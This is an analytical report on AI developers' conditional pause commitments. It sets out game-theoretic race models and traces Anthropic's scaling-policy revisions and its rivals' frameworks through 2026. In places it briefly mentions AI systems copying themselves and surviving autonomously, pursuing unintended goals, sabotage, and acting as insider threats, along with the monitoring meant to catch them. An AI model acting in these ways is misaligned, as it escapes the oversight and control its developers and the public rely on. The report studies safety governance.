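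The firms can keep the cartel from collapsing by lowering their prices until each earns 15, at which point cheating gains only 30 and is no longer worthwhile. Rotemberg and Saloner compared this with a cartel that can choose only between the full monopoly price and all-out competition. That cartel breaks down completely when demand is high. It also holds together in fewer conditions than the flexible one, because its breakdowns make it worth less to its members, who therefore lose less by cheating.

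Most if-then commitments to pause give developers only two options, stopping or carrying on. By Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning, developers might keep a commitment that let them continue slowly when the temptation to break it was strongest, even if they would break one that required a full stop. But the looser commitment would then only limit the pace of development, and it would offer the least protection when the danger was greatest.

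The comparison has limits. Demand in the model rises and falls at random, so a boom this year does not affect what the firms expect next year. A dangerous AI capability doesn't go away, and if it also makes future cooperation more valuable, the punishment for breaking the commitment grows along with the temptation to break it. The evidence on actual cartels is also mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the model in the behavior of railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, an empirical study of manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in concentrated industries during either booms or recessions, but it did find that prices moved against the business cycle more in industries with high margins, as the theory predicts.

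### When one side is about to become much stronger

A party may also break its promise because it fears that its rival will soon be too strong to restrain. Fearon used this idea in 1995 to explain why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon also described a related problem: when a concession shifts the balance of power, the state that makes it is less able to refuse the next one. A leading developer might see a pause as such a concession if it expected its rivals to keep catching up during the pause.

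In 2006 another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed that these problems share a common structure. Two actors divide a stream of benefits whose total present value is *B*. Either can use force to secure a share for itself, though this destroys some of the benefits. *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are the amounts that each could secure at time *t*, and actor 1 is becoming stronger. Bargaining breaks down if

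> δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The rising actor could secure more by waiting one period. If that gain is larger than what it and its rival together save by not using force, the rising actor cannot credibly promise the rival enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the rival acts now.

For AI, "force" could mean abandoning the pause and racing, or something harsher such as attacking a rival's data centers. The terms then translate roughly as follows:

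- *B* is the total value, to both sides, of developing AI without a race.
- *M*₁(*t*) is what the side closest to automating AI research could secure by racing today.
- *M*₁(*t* + 1) is what it could secure one period later, once its AI systems had improved themselves.
- *M*₂(*t*) is what its rival could secure by racing or sabotage before that happened.
- δ is, as before, the weight that both sides give to the next period.

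In Fearon's version, if both sides care a great deal about the future, the deal fails when *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the benefits that force destroys and *D* is the coming increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If a race would destroy 20 percent of the value at stake, only a shift of more than 25 percentage points breaks the deal. If it would destroy 5 percent, a shift of just over 5 points is enough, and if it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

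The inequality can apply even though a pause that everybody kept would prevent the shift. The trigger fires because a developer has the dangerous capability or is close to it. That developer might keep its model during the pause, and could resume work at any time and be far ahead within months. Its rivals have to decide at the outset whether to rely on its promise. The two actors in Powell's argument have complete information about each other, so failed monitoring doesn't cause the breakdown. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise concludes that verification slows the race during development but leaves an unstable final stage, in which a player may try to break out.

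The inequality compares the shift in a *single* period with the whole benefit of peace. If an increase of 50 points in one period would break a deal, the same deal might survive five increases of 10 points, because the sides could adjust the terms as they went along. This is a reason to slow AI development before the trigger as well as to stop at it.

### What the models of AI races predict

The best-known model of an AI race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, suggests that close races are the most dangerous. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

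To be sure of winning, a leader must therefore keep its safety level below the size of its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level just under 0.3 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. A team with no lead would lose to such a rival if it took any precautions. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model also implies that teams may take more risks when they know too much about one another's progress, which counts against relying on transparency to sustain a pause.

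In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude that a lagging state that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will cut corners on safety because it has little other hope of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up. They also found that making the riskiest technologies safer may help less than expected, or even backfire, because rivals that had been holding back start to use them. Safeguards developed during a pause could have the same effect when work resumes.

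Roussel and colleagues model the choice to pause directly. Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Each state's choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks this disaster would be, relative to a safe victory, which has a value of 1. The formulas in their appendix give how bad the disaster would have to be for each state to choose to pause. The table shows the case where the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part.

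| Feared cost of losing control at which… | Equal rivals | Leader with an 88 percent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| the leader pauses if the laggard does | 1.6 | Any cost |
| the laggard pauses if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| the leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| the laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Two equally matched states both race if the feared harm is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does. Above 8.9, both pause regardless. Roussel and colleagues emphasize that racing dominates when the states are nearly level, because the temptation to sprint is strongest then.

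However, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formulas imply that a *mutual* pause is easiest to sustain between equals. A leader that is far ahead gains little by racing while its rival pauses, but a laggard in the same position gains a lot, so it won't accept a joint pause until the harm it fears reaches 3.6, more than double the figure for equals. This is compatible with their original finding, which was about how much safety the winner gives up. A small lead may produce both the most reckless race and the one that the parties could most easily agree to stop.

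Reducing the prize for winning helps. If the loser still got 30 percent of the value of winning, the first threshold for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. But the model probably makes pausing look more attractive than it is. In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing AI with maximum safety and can still win the race, whereas a real pause would stop its work. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that states in the model choose only once, so none can punish a breach.

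### When each would stop if the other did

If the danger is great enough and everyone can see it, a developer isn't tempted to race when its rival has stopped. Most of the arguments for expecting defection depend on that temptation. At a *q* of 0.2 in the worked game, racing against a paused rival has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 3 for pausing too. Neither developer then wants to break the pause, however impatient it is. They no longer need to punish each other, but each still needs to believe that the other will stop.

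Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is already what they call a trust dilemma. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they point out that the same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. A state that cares mainly about survival should therefore prefer to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that racing is against a state's own interest, partly because it makes its opponents more likely to race. Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

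Some AI leaders talk as if they were in such a game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither man gave up anything by saying this, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do once the trigger is crossed.

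*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and works out when the preference would be genuine. In its model, two profit-seeking firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. As long as further progress would increase a firm's profits at a higher rate than it risks disaster, the firm carries on even if its rival has stopped. Once the rate of risk is higher, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

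Competition delays the point at which firms stop. In one example, each of two firms earns more revenue as its own capability grows. If market share is fixed, the firms stop when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3. If being ahead wins customers, they may continue until it reaches 0.8, more than three times as far into the race. So even firms that would eventually stop together may do so long after a cautious observer would want them to. If each can immediately see the other stop, though, neither will go beyond that point.

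The authors reach a similar conclusion about slowing down in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Here firms can resume after stopping, and safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on an average measure of the danger of racing, the "effective hazard":

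- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, pacing and racing are both self-enforcing, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains self-enforcing and all-out racing does not, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never did.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because the firms give up less by waiting for it. A larger β, meaning fiercer rivalry, widens the middle range, where the outcome depends on the firms' expectations.

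These results make a strong case against assuming that everyone will defect. The firms in both papers are selfish and have no government above them, yet they can still hold back. But they also know, and agree on, how dangerous the technology is at every stage. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite statements by experts, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that the least worried developer or government is worried enough to prefer stopping. And if developers can't tell where the danger begins, they may behave more like the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

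Parties that agree about the danger may still break the commitment. In the worked game at a *q* of 0.2, a developer facing a rival that races can expect a payoff of −19 if it races too and −20 if it stops. Both outcomes are terrible, but it races because stopping would not make it any safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "cancellation effect", in which a player that faces the same chance of ruin whatever it does gains no protection by waiting.

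The result changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If disaster is twice as likely with two racers as with one, joining the race has an expected payoff of −39 and staying out still has −20, so the developer stops. The decision therefore depends largely on whether the developer thinks its own work adds to the danger. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals may think its work reduces the danger, and feel a duty to stay ahead.

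Secrecy also makes defection more likely. Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model to firms that can hide a new system for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds, so at moderate levels of danger pacing holds only if the delay is short. At high levels of danger, pacing can hold however long the delay is. With the values above (safety at half of top speed, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard), reducing the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest delay at which pacing can hold to about a seventh of its previous length.

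*Racing to Ruin* models two firms for which stopping is permanent. The firm that stops first stands still while its rival, not yet aware of this, keeps advancing and risking disaster. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends this way, even when neither firm is a fanatic. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

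## What did AI companies do when their own triggers came near?

Anthropic's record is the fullest test of these predictions, because it published the first frontier safety framework and several of its triggers have since come near. It put the promised safeguards in place when they were practical, but when they looked likely to require a long pause, it withdrew the rule that would have required one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also added safeguards as their models approached dangerous levels. No company has reported a long pause forced by its own rule.

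A company whose model is nearing a trigger can carry out the promised response, redefine the trigger or withdraw the commitment. Redefining the trigger is the hardest to judge, because the same change can both correct a bad test and postpone an expensive response.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-2 applied to the models that existed then, and ASL-3 to more capable ones, such as a model that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them once it better understood what such models would be like. It would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI, the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train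 or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause in a footnote, which GovAI says grew broader. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, a year later, covered ordinary competition. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would press the US government to regulate.

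The policy has gone through eight revisions, which Anthropic lists in a changelog.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a trigger for state weapons programs, splits the trigger for AI research in two, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
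| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Withdraws the pause rule and introduces risk reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the trigger for AI research and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the trigger for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
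| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the trigger for AI research again and changes who sees unredacted reports |

When Anthropic missed a requirement of its own policy, it usually responded by loosening the requirement. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. These lapses were small, and few companies would have disclosed them voluntarily. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer.

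The same version, which took effect in October 2024, stopped requiring ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own. The ability instead triggered only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that, at the level the original policy specified, it was not dangerous enough to need the stricter safeguards.

### A response that Anthropic could afford

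On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because its new model, Claude Opus 4, had come near the biological trigger.

Karnofsky, who was working on the policy inside Anthropic, described the work required beyond building the filters, which were AI models known as classifiers. Staff had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and handle complaints about harmless requests that they blocked. Staff also had to decide which customers to exempt and make sure that partners selling access to the model ran the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal. It also gave one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to take part in every decision that might weaken the filters.

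This is the clearest case of a company doing what it had promised, and Anthropic says the filters have improved since. Karnofsky, who credits the policy with this result, is unsure whether it was worth so much effort. The filters did not stop Anthropic from selling the model or training the next one. The company had promised to pause only if safeguards were late, and they were on time.

The security half of the response is less clear. ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. On May 14, eight days before activation, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control from the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for defeating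 the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model.

The reasoning is plausible, although one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend. A company that decides a week before a deadline that part of the requirement was unnecessary may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have decided the same if better security had already been in place. Karnofsky later wrote that one interpretation of the security standard was achievable but not very ambitious, while another was ambitious but, in his opinion, not reasonably achievable.

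### The trigger for AI research moves up

After March 2025, the policy had two triggers for automated AI research. A model would meet the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Once a model met the lower trigger, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing unintended goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

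On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, along with the duty to write an affirmative case. GovAI points out that the new version's single threshold, two years of AI progress in a single year, matches how Anthropic had previously interpreted the higher threshold.

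Anthropic carried out part of the response anyway. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the February announcement. Such a report covers much of the same ground as an affirmative case, and the company could write it without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain trigger, and it would have been just as sensible if the trigger had stayed in place.

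Two later revisions clarified the remaining trigger by ruling out interpretations under which it would have been met sooner. Version 3.1 made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend might well stay steady, which is a reasonable distinction. Just four months later, the company declared the threshold met, so if the revisions were meant to avoid that declaration, they did not succeed.

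### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had often left it in the "zone of ambiguity", which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level. Finally, the safeguards for more capable models would be very hard for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the intent of the policy.

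Anthropic says it already recognized the last of these reasons in 2023, when it thought the safeguards for some later thresholds would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve unilaterally. It expected that the world would see the danger by the time those thresholds were reached and that governments would help. If it was surprised that governments had not helped, the change of plan was not time-inconsistent. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that its promise depended on help from governments, and it could have made that a condition from the start.

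According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and most people understood the old policy to require protecting the weights against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He did not think slowing down like this was a good idea for Anthropic. The company withdrew its commitment to pause after at least one of the policy's main architects had concluded that a pause would probably be needed.

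The new policy presents this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In June it argued again that a pause by one laboratory would only change who led the field. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

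This argument has considerable merit, but it assumes that the company that stays in the race will remain careful. One critic of the rewrite objected that caution is not a fixed trait. A developer that moves as fast as a reckless rival is no longer cautious, whatever its intentions. The argument is also weakest for a company with a long lead, which could pause for a while without letting a competitor take the lead. Anthropic concedes this by committing to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

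GovAI and Karnofsky disagree about whether a lone pause might persuade others. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led to action on the collective problem. Karnofsky expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a pause would "simply make us look deluded and over-alarmist" while helping rivals raise money and recruit. He thought some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. No leading company has tried a lone pause, so neither can point to an example.

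Karnofsky's best argument is that dropping the old rule lets staff report risks more honestly. Under that rule, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have had dire consequences for the company, so its staff were under constant pressure to find that the model had not crossed it, or that the safeguards were good enough. Without the rule, they can report a high risk and carry on. This probably makes reports more candid. But the same argument applies to almost any trigger whose response would harm the company that does the testing. Having outsiders do the testing would be another solution.

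### What replaced the rule

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it now only recommends protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The safety goals are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a risk report on its models, including some used only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

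GovAI identifies a less obvious change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters whenever Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. In those cases, Anthropic would have kept the strict safeguards under the old policy but doesn't have to adopt them under the new one.

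If Anthropic thinks the danger from the whole industry is high, it can justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add little to that danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the risk report, which must explain what Anthropic has done to alert the public and promote regulation. These procedural requirements do constrain the company, but much less than a rule to stop would.

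The Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months before its deadline, the company completed a method for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. The target was to match the combined findings of everyone in its "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Karnofsky believes that ambitious but achievable goals like this motivate staff better than goals derived from an abstract idea of low risk. If he is right, the new policy may produce more safety work than the old one, but a company that chooses goals because they are achievable will rarely need to pause to meet them.

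GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but its view improved on closer reading. It considered three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. It preferred the last, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But version 3.0 allows the same argument, so the temptation remains. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

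In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered that appropriate. The latest version of its policy adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. Every company is already free to choose whether to pause, and an if-then commitment is meant to limit that choice.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

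Oliver Habryka thinks it did. After version 3.0 appeared, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He had been asking them about a different promise, not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had broken. They answered that any such promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. By his account, some said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but none said that it would apply only if other companies adopted something similar.

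Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had defended these policies in a 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Critics of the rewrite now quoted his old statements to him. He replied that he had been answering people who claimed the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause, although its text explicitly did. He said he had always been clear that the theory behind such policies depended on their becoming regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he said people should expect less from the policies, and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

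His critics answered that if a company can rewrite a commitment whenever its leaders no longer like it, a pause really depends on whether the leaders want one, a condition the text never mentioned. Another commenter said that people had relied on the promise, even in choosing careers, and had expected the company to change the safeguards, not remove the if-then structure.

Karnofsky said in his defense that he had never aimed for a substantial voluntary pause. He had hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and create more agreement about the risks. He had discussed escape clauses from the beginning and had always expected the first version to change beyond recognition. He asked critics to specify who had promised what and who had relied on it, and said he had seen few specifics. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong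 impression of a unilateral commitment.

That last concession supports much of Habryka's complaint. Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment included an escape clause, but most readers of a safety policy do not expect to find the most important condition in a footnote. GovAI similarly judged that the commitment was always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and failed to correct that impression. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

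Anthropic changed the rule publicly, by the procedure in its policy, and did not carry on past a trigger while the rule was in force, so it did not defect in the strict sense. Whether it changed the rule or broke it made little practical difference to someone who relied on the pause. But the public change was considerably better for regulators and rivals than a secret breach, since before any model crossed the higher threshold, they at least learned not to expect Anthropic to stop.

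### After the threshold

On November 10, less than nine months after dropping the pause rule, Anthropic stated in its share filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy's plan for this situation, the company is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It is also to complete major security research, assess its models' behavior systematically and submit its reports on all this to outside review. None of these steps requires a pause. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding and had not announced it separately in its newsroom or on its policy page.

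If version 2.2 had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to pause or use its escape clause around this time, if Karnofsky was right about what the old rule required. This is uncertain because the old threshold was worded differently and concerned what a particular model could do, whereas the company based its November finding on models it expected to build. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to observing what an if-then commitment would have done at its most expensive trigger. The stakes were also unusually high because, nine days after the filing, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, call the largest initial public offering ever.

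Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On November 30, it announced that it would delay training its next model by six weeks so that it could improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

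The delay was real restraint, and it came 20 days after Anthropic declared its threshold met. But Anthropic's leaders chose it at the time, and no rule required it. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he favored slowing it. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also an if-then promise, but its trigger is the company's own opinion, which outsiders cannot test.

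The delay also seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, which suggests investors didn't expect a six-week delay to weaken its position. They might react very differently to a longer delay, so this one is poor evidence of how Anthropic would behave if restraint were expensive.

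### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI kept a rule to halt development, but set a distant threshold for it. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

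OpenAI treats a model as "critical" for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress. Three months at OpenAI's fivefold speed would bring more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate. If OpenAI waited for this speedup, rather than halting once it judged a model to be a superhuman scientist, it would halt only after much of the acceleration had happened.

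OpenAI's framework has also changed. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, and the 2025 version moved it to other policies. The 2025 version also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

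In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as "high" in biology. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice do severe harm, but it added safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it classified a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high" in cybersecurity and released it with restrictions on some uses. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an interpretation it settled on only after classifying the model.

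Google DeepMind calls its triggers "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each of them, much like Karnofsky's buffer. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, if a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. A company that may respond to an alarming test by running another can put off a pause for some time. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical level needs a favorable safety review before release, and at the advanced levels for AI research the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

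In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It added safeguards and released the model. An earlier Gemini model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. All three companies responded in much the same way when a model came near a trigger for misuse. They added safeguards without waiting for proof that the trigger had been reached, and they continued to sell their models.

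### Compliance without a pause

Few people have measured whether companies keep their voluntary promises about AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The average score was a little over 50 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

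The scores rest on what companies disclose, so a company that keeps its good security secret would score badly. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause. The low score for security is still worrying, because the safeguards companies need at their highest thresholds depend heavily on security. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

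No company has reported a long forced pause. This could mean that the commitments are working, since a company that builds its safeguards on time doesn't have to stop. That describes what happened with the biological triggers in 2025 fairly well. It could also mean that the triggers are set so high or worded so loosely that they rarely apply, or that companies change them when they get too close to meeting them. Anthropic had its safeguards ready for the biological trigger, but it had dropped its pause rule before the research trigger fired, and a count of pauses wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

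The sample is also tiny, and the three companies are not independent cases, since they read one another's policies and often copy them. A company could have held back a model for months under its own rule without telling anyone, although it would have had good reason to take credit for doing so. Karnofsky, who has inside knowledge of one of these companies and helped invent the policies, does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of one. So far, no company has contradicted him by keeping its pause rule when the rule became expensive.

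## How have triggers agreed in advance fared outside AI?

AI companies have been publishing conditional promises only since 2023. Governments have tied future responses to agreed triggers for much longer, and some of those triggers have been met when the response was painful. Four cases, two from public finance and two from arms control, illustrate what makes such rules hold or fail. They do not give a success rate, because they are well known largely for the trouble they caused, and rules that kept everyone below the trigger would have drawn less attention.

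| | EU deficit rule | US automatic cuts | Iran snapback | Naval escalator clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deficit above 3 percent of GDP | A deficit above target (1985), or no savings bill by a deadline (2011) | A serious breach by Iran | An outsider builds a ship above the limits |
| Who could declare it | Finance ministers, on the Commission's advice | Budget officials | Any party to the nuclear deal | Any party to the treaty |
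| If nobody acted next | The procedure stalled | The cuts took effect | Sanctions returned after 30 days | The ship limits stayed |
| What breaking the rule was worth | Avoiding budget cuts of 0.8 percent of GDP in a year | Billions of dollars in spending | For Iran, uranium close to weapons grade | Larger battleships than the other parties |
| Could the bound party rewrite it? | Yes, together with the other governments | Yes, by passing a law | No | Yes, together with the other parties |
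| Outcome | No fines for France or Germany | Cuts in 1986 and 2013, later relaxed | Sanctions restored, but Russia and China reject them | Limit raised from 35,000 to 45,000 tons |

### The European deficit rule

In the Maastricht treaty, members of the European Union agreed to keep their yearly budget deficits within 3 percent of GDP. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines for dealing with any country that exceeded the limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors deficits and recommends action, but national finance ministers, meeting as the Council, must vote at each stage. They decide whether a deficit is excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the country does too little, they can give it formal notice and eventually impose fines.

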